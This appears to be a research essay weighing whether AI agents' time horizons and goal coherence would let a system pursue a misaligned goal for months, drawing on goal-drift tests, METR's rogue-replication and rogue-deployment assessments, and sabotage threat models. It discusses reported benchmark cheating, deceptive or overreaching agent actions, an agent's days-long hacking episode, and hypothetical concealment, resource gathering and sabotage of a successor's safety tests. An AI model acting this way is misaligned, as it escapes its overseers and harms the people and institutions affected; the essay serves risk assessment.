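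Success rates fell sharply as the tasks got longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5 models succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. If tasks of the second length had been two short tasks in a row, with an independent chance of success on each, the rate would have been about 86%. The agents could do the parts separately but had much more trouble combining them.

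Two experts sorted 40 failed runs into seven categories. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84, then labeled failures on a large scale. Agreement with one person doesn't show that the labels are right, especially when two experts agreed with each other less.

The appendix covers 1,995 failures by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 (though some captions name older models). Planning errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order, were the largest category in every domain:

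| Domain | Share of failures due to planning errors | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 74.9% | Missed changes in the environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 36.7% | Misread or unclear instructions 25.9%, missed changes 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |
| Databases | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 94.9% | – |

Planning errors are mostly failures of skill or judgment. The category closest to losing the goal is what Wang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent stops following an instruction that is still in the model's context. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data, and much later the agent proposes deleting part of the index for that data.

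Forgetting of this kind was rare. Together with memory limits and false assumptions, it made up 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures, but memory limits alone were 18.3%, which leaves at most 2.5% for forgetting. The same subtraction gives at most 4.4% for Claude. Memory limits can also make an agent lose its goal, when the goal is in the part of the record that no longer fits. More often, perhaps, the agent loses a detail, such as a number it saw earlier. (The main text gives the three categories a larger combined share, 27.5%.)

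These figures may understate lapses in coherence. The labelling rule favours the immediate cause, so when an agent plans badly because it has forgotten a rule, the failure may be counted under planning. The robot tasks also gave agents little chance to drift, because the agents wrote the whole plan before the arm moved.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This would be important evidence about coherence, but their appendix breaks failures down by domain and model rather than by length, so the size of the shift is unclear.

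Newer agents still fail many long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), the best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of 77 long tasks carried out through typed commands. The paper suggests that agents struggle to keep working productively, preserve their progress and reason about each step. Completion rates alone can't show how much each difficulty contributes to the failures.

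### Measuring goal drift directly

Another approach is to give an agent a goal, put pressure on it to do something else, and record what it does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the simulated investment fund to do this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An agent has to maximise profit or minimise emissions, and messages from stakeholders and others push it toward the other goal. Every agent they tested drifted from its goal to some degree in long runs under pressure.

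Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in March 2026. They measure drift at each step from the money invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal (A), the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal (B) and the total budget (T):

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

Drift ranges from 0, for an agent that sticks to its goal perfectly, to 1, for one that switches completely. If a $100 million fund has $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2.

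GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps under pressure, but every newer model, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost exactly zero drift. Most newer models also drifted little over 45 steps in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest.

The newer models kept to the goal less reliably when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. An agent that continues its own or another agent's work could therefore inherit a mistake about the goal. But most models recovered well in the emergency-room version, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

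Agents can also fail because they hold on to a goal for too long. When the researchers changed the fund's instructions from profit to low emissions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

Drift can also have a consistent direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Violations tended to become more frequent over time, particularly under pressure. An agent that drifts from its instructions like this may be coherently pursuing something else.

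All these tests are simpler than real work. In the investment fund test, the agent chooses between two goals and the right action is always fairly clear. Long projects add other risks. When an agent's record grows too long, its scaffold may replace the older parts with a summary, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can silently erase material. The agent can't follow a rule that the summary leaves out.

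It is also hard to decide what counts as drift when circumstances change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that acts on a mistaken reading of what its commander wanted. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but as of August these were still at an early stage and not standardised.

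### How much of the gap is due to coherence

A lack of coherence probably explains only a small part of the gap between clean and messy work, at least on tasks of up to a few hours. Much of the gap appears on tasks so short that an agent has little chance to drift. AM-Bench's runs lasted at most five minutes, yet leaving out the goal cut success by more than half, even after allowing for the questions agents asked. GPT-6 Astra also kept to its assignment when it misread its pilot experiment.

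Losing or changing the goal may cause only a few percent of all failures on messy tasks, though a fifth or even a third is possible. A lack of coherence contributes to the performance gap between clean and messy tasks only if agents lose or change the goal more often on messy ones. The estimate would be higher if giving up counts as losing the goal, since the agent abandoned the task too early in half of the failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues read.

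The evidence is too weak to support even a rough figure for projects lasting days or weeks. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models released in 2025, and the drift tests lasted only a few dozen steps. In a long, messy project, an agent has more time to drift from its goal, faces more distractions and often starts with a less clear goal.

Researchers could get a better estimate by running the same agents on clean and messy versions of long tasks, with and without regular reminders of the goal. If reminders helped much more on the messy versions, losing track of the goal would explain a good part of the gap. If they made little difference, a lack of skill, context or good judgment would be a more likely cause.

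## What sustained misaligned pursuit would demand

The long project that matters most for AI safety is one that nobody assigned, such as an AI system spending several months trying to gain money and computing power for a goal of its own. This example is hypothetical, but it is close to a threat METR calls rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and maintain the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown.

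In November 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or anything OpenAI might build from it in the next six months, could do this. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive extrapolation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR expected the figure to stay below 20 hours unless the trend broke. It thought even a 20-hour horizon fell short of what rogue replication requires, partly because agents did much worse outside benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated horizons as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in practice.

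The best public models now have horizons of about a work week, twice METR's 20 hours. METR didn't say what horizon would be enough for sustained misaligned pursuit, so passing 20 hours doesn't show that agents are ready for it. But any reassurance that they aren't ready must now come almost entirely from the gap between benchmark and real-world performance, and that gap may be different for misaligned pursuit than for office work. This section uses one of METR's eight-hour tasks for comparison, which is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

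### The system's own goal

The benchmark task states its goal, a thirtyfold speedup. Real requests are often vaguer, and agents do worse on them. In AM-Bench, leaving out the goal cut agents' success by more than half. A system with its own goal wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't have to work out what somebody else wants. Failures on underspecified tasks therefore exaggerate how far such a system falls short, and a horizon measured with clear instructions is a better guide to what it could do.

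A system trying to pass as ordinary could still lack other information. It would run into many unwritten rules, and AM-Bench's agents hardly ever noticed that a rule was missing.

The best reply is that the system's own goal may be vague too. A benchmark designer states the goal in a sentence, but a goal that a system picked up by accident in training might be no more definite than a person's wish to be important. Such a goal wouldn't specify how much computing power is enough, or how much risk to take to get more. This might hardly matter at first, since money and computing power are useful for many goals and the system could collect them without deciding what they were for. It would matter more once the system had to choose between spending them and waiting.

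The goal may also be unstable. Newer models barely drifted from their goal when they ran a simulated investment fund, but their instructions stated it and the test lasted 30 steps. A private goal would have to last for months without anyone restating it. The system could write the goal into its notes, but people might read them. Otherwise, the goal might be lost the next time the scaffold summarised the record.

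There is little direct evidence on how stable such a goal would be. According to METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR wasn't aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Work that only has to function

A system working for itself has no maintainer or client to satisfy. Its programs only have to run, so automatic grading is closer than holistic grading to the standard it would face.

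It also wouldn't have to respect the rules of a task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which it cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. That is a factor of at least 24, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, the same choice moved METR's estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

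If only rules hold an agent back, the published horizon understates what it could do without them. But 270 hours is far outside the range that METR considers reliable, and a lot of cheating on benchmarks only raises the score. An agent that fakes a thirtyfold speedup, for example, still has a slow program. Some cheating would also work outside benchmarks, because people can be fooled too, but a system that needs computing power can't get it by faking a test result.

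The work would also have to go unnoticed. Success in the trading-tool task does not depend on whether anybody finds the agent's behaviour odd, but in the months-long project, many people might each see a small part of what the system was doing, and any of them might question it. METR lists stealth, strategic judgment and modelling adversaries among the things agents were markedly worse at in early 2026. Benchmark horizons do not measure stealth, so they overstate agents' readiness for such a project.

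METR's study of code reviews gives a limited sense of the difficulty. Maintainers rejected most of the AI patches that had passed every test, so experienced reviewers who look closely often find something they don't like. But they were looking for bad code, not bad intentions, and most work is never reviewed that closely.

### Slow results and no grade

An agent speeding up a program can time each new version. If a test takes a minute, the agent can run 480 in eight hours. A real-world project might take a week to show whether a decision was good, which allows 26 tests in six months, and other things will change during each of those weeks.

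Agents are bad at this even on a small scale. Kwa and colleagues found that in two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function and had reason to limit its probes. GPT-6 Astra failed similarly in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI, when it mistook a flaw in its own setup for a finding.

On the other hand, money is a kind of score, because a balance goes up or down without anyone having to grade it. Large parts of the project might also break down into pieces that a program can check. METR found that agents were already completing projects of that kind that would take human experts days or weeks, so the horizon may be about right for those pieces.

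However, a balance doesn't show which decision raised it or whether anyone has become suspicious. The system would most need to know about suspicion, but would get the least feedback on it. A quiet month could mean that nobody had noticed or that an investigation had begun, and the system couldn't tell which until it was too late to respond. Overall, the horizon overstates readiness on this feature, more for planning than for programming.

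### Mistakes and second chances

The agent in the benchmark can break the trading tool fifty times and restore it each time, but in the hypothetical case, one mistake in front of the wrong person could end the project. METR has always been open about the benchmark's tolerance for mistakes. Transformer quotes its statement that very few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because timing people on tasks that did would cost more.

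Small risks of that kind add up over a long period. If the system has a chance r of making a fatal mistake in any given week, and the weeks are independent, its chance of lasting n weeks is

(1 − r)ⁿ

| Weekly chance of a fatal mistake | Chance of lasting 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 77% |
| 3% | 45% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 6% |

The weekly risk has to stay below about 2.6% for even odds of lasting six months. The relevant horizon is therefore closer to a 97% horizon than a 50% one, and nobody has measured horizons near that level. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which is more than METR's whole suite had in January. He also notes that some work is only worth handing to an AI if it succeeds more than 98% of the time.

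But many failures do no harm, and a plan that earns nothing may waste only the computing time it used. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. If attempts are that cheap, a low chance of success may be good enough. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would have about a 7% chance at a project that would take a person 1,000 hours, or roughly six months. Twenty independent attempts would give it a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, which the 50% horizon alone would not show.

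That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve to a task 25 times as long as the horizon. The attempts would also be far from independent, since Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI usually passes all its runs at a task or fails them all. And if people discovered one attempt, they would start looking for the other nineteen. Repetition helps when failures go unnoticed, but it also makes it more likely that one will be noticed.

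### People who respond

In the trading tool task, nothing works against the agent. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task in their 2025 suite required the agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents, though five involved writing code that could withstand an adversary. They also say their tasks may differ systematically from the ones that matter for risk.

A system gathering resources for itself would face opponents who learn. Banks look for fraud, companies look for intruders, and the police may get involved. Each can change its defences after an incident, so a method that worked in the first month may fail in the third. METR expected that operating under such conditions would require much more robustness, on much more complex work, than its benchmark does. A longer benchmark task is harder only because there is more to get right, but each extra week of gathering resources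 also gives someone another chance to notice.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much difference opposition makes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether those models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

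METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, so they may have been able to start something like the hypothetical project. But METR also concluded that they lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust. According to the June report, they couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

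That assessment is now nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Clean-task horizons have roughly tripled since Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, if METR's uncertain 12-hour figure for that model is about right. No comparable measurement exists of how much agents have improved at dealing with opponents.

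Opposition is probably the feature for which the horizon most overstates readiness, even though institutions are often slow to respond. A "high-priority effort" begins only after someone decides the matter is a high priority, and a small operation might go on for a long time because no one is looking for it. But I think this helps a system most if it stays small, and the system in this case is trying to grow.

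### What an insider knows

METR measures time horizons on work that is new to the agent. An agent that a company uses every day may be able to draw on the company's code, documents and past conversations, so its horizon on that company's work could be longer than the published one.

If a job takes a newcomer 16 hours but an insider only six, an agent with the insider's knowledge and a benchmark horizon of six hours has a 50% chance of completing it. In this respect the horizon understates the agent's readiness, but only where that knowledge is relevant.

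But an agent can have access to context without using it well. OpenAI's agents work on OpenAI's own projects, and in October they still completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An insider's knowledge would also be useful mainly to a system that was misusing its developer's computers, and much less useful to one that was trying to earn money elsewhere, in a setting it didn't know. And the company that supplies this context is also best placed to watch what the agent does with it.

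### Models that nobody outside has measured

The strongest model in existence may not be on METR's chart. METR doesn't publish a model's horizon until the model is public, and it tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When it last updated the earlier version in May, three notable public models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no horizon.

Even models that METR has tested may be stronger than its results can show. In June, METR couldn't put an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 because it didn't have enough difficult tasks ready. Its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September but became public on 9 November. Until then, anyone outside METR and Anthropic was relying on older evidence.

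How much this matters depends on how far ahead companies' internal models are. In its 2025 assessment, METR allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days before release. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 60-day lead makes the internal horizon about 1.5 times as long as the public one, or 58 hours when the public one is 40. A six-month lead would make it about three times as long. These corrections are modest compared with some others, unless a company has made a sudden jump in capability.

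Outsiders would have trouble telling if it had. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, and any company taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Although an unreleased model is stronger than the chart suggests, it may be less able to use that strength, because it usually has fewer users and less access to the world than a public model, and its developer may watch it more closely.

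### A messiness score for the case

The 16 messiness factors allow a rough comparison between this project and METR's tasks. This is one way to score it, using the same groups as before:

| Group | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 2 of 2 | There is no ready check on progress, and causes are hard to separate. |
| Resources | 1 of 1 | Secrecy is valuable and hard to replace once lost. |
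| Reversibility | 2 of 2 | The system can't return to the start, and a weak professional could easily ruin the project early on. |
| Changing surroundings | 1 of 1 | The world moves on whatever the system does. |
| Other agents | 1–2 of 2 | Opponents exploit weak play. The need for real-time coordination depends on the details. |
| Unclear goals | 0–3 of 3 | These factors concern instructions and scoring, and the case has neither. |
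| Novelty | 2 of 2 | Staying unnoticed is an unusual constraint, and the system has to find things out as it goes. |
| Self-modification | 0–2 of 2 | The system might or might not need to build tools for itself or improve itself. |
| Origin | 0–1 of 1 | It is a whole project that nobody has simplified, but it isn't anyone's job. |

The total is between 9 and 16, and 12 seems a reasonable guess. That is higher than the score of any task METR rated, and about the same as the score for writing a good research paper. Most of the uncertainty comes from applying a form designed for assigned tasks to something nobody assigned. Raters would also disagree about several points that the table treats as settled. For example, a strict rater could decide that secrecy is not a "resource", which would lower the minimum to 8.

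Turning the score into a horizon is more doubtful still. METR's rated tasks averaged 3.2 points. If every point above that had the effect of making a task 45% longer, as in the 2025 data, the horizon on this project would be

1.45^(12 − 3.2) ≈ 26

times shorter than on the rated tasks, which would turn a 40-hour work week into about an hour and a half. A score of 9 would give between four and five hours, and a score of 16 about 20 minutes. These numbers are worth having mainly because the range is so wide. They rest on the same doubtful extrapolation as the estimate for research papers.

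The score also adds points for a task's difficulties without subtracting any for its advantages. In this case, the system knows its own goal, can ignore standards of style, may be able to make many attempts, and might have an insider's knowledge. A research paper and this project could both score 12, even though the paper has to satisfy expert reviewers and the project only has to avoid alarming anyone.

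On balance, I think the clean-task horizon overstates readiness for this project. The features that make the project harder than clean tasks, especially opposition and irreversible mistakes, could stop it outright, while the features that help mostly make the work faster or easier. But nobody has measured most of these effects, and a large enough gain in raw ability could make up for the added difficulty.

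### Harm that takes only a short time

All of this assumes that misaligned pursuit becomes dangerous only when a system can act coherently for months. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption.

People are giving agents access to important systems so that the agents can do useful work. An agent with that access can do damage without acquiring anything else first. In discussing its own threat models, METR says that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without being able to replicate or automate research, because they could sabotage activities at AI developers or other institutions that rely heavily on agents. Undetected sabotage could leave people less able to deal with later risks.

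In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a personal case for taking the threat seriously. He is concerned with AI at roughly human level, well beyond the models of the time but short of superintelligence. In his view, a dangerous system needs to be in a position where its work matters, but it needn't be able to outwit the whole world.

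METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 didn't pose a significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible. Because the wording covers "later" outcomes, it could include actions that take the model only minutes but contribute to a catastrophe long afterwards.

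Steering within assigned work needs even less persistence. A hiring manager with a slight preference for graduates of one college may not be aware of it and never plans past the next interview, but after ten years the firm employs many more of those graduates than it otherwise would. An AI system could have a similar effect if it favored the same kind of option whenever a choice was close. The people assigning the work would supply the hard parts of a long project, including the schedule, the access and the reason for the system to be involved.

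Coherence would still matter, but across thousands of separate tasks. Hägele and colleagues' measure of whether a model's errors point in the same direction is more relevant to this than a task horizon is. An agent that couldn't complete a two-hour job might still have a perfectly consistent preference, so a short horizon is no reassurance against this kind of harm.

A consistent preference does leave evidence. If an agent faces 1,000 choices between equally good options and picks the same side 550 times, no single choice looks wrong, but the probability of picking that side at least 550 times by chance is less than one in a thousand. Someone who kept count could detect the preference, but they would first need to know what to count.

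An agent also doesn't need a goal of its own to persist at something its developers never wanted. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* that in July 2026 an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems in an episode that lasted days. But a security expert quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said the agent was doing what it had been asked to do.

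### Whether the harm would last

The counter-argument is that people can usually recover from a short burst of harm by restoring backups, revoking access and switching the agent off. For humanity to lose control of AI systems permanently, something has to keep people from regaining it by responding to each new thing they try. A system that can start a rogue deployment but can't make it robust in this way may cause expensive and frightening harm, but only for a short time.

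This argument still partly applies to sabotage. If a model's actions only contribute to a later catastrophe, something else has to bring it about. That would most likely be a more capable AI system, perhaps one whose safety testing the earlier model had undermined. The later system would then need to sustain its pursuit over a long horizon, which the earlier model could not do.

A model with a short horizon can still matter a great deal if a model with a long one is only a year away, and at the recent pace horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The first model could help the second without sharing its goal. A model that hid flaws in its successor's safety tests merely to get a good score would help the successor just as much as one that wanted the successor to escape.

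Steering can also last without any system defending it. If people don't notice that an agent influenced their decisions, they have no reason to reverse them, and after a few years other decisions will depend on those. The firm full of graduates from one college can keep hiring from that college without the original manager, because the graduates now do the hiring.

The counter-argument is strongest when applied to a system that acts openly while people want to stop it. Such a system would probably need to stay coherent for months and have many other abilities that clean tasks don't test. The counter-argument is weaker when nobody has noticed a problem, and it fails for any single act with disastrous, irreversible consequences. Whether an agent could commit such an act depends less on its task horizon than on what people have connected it to.
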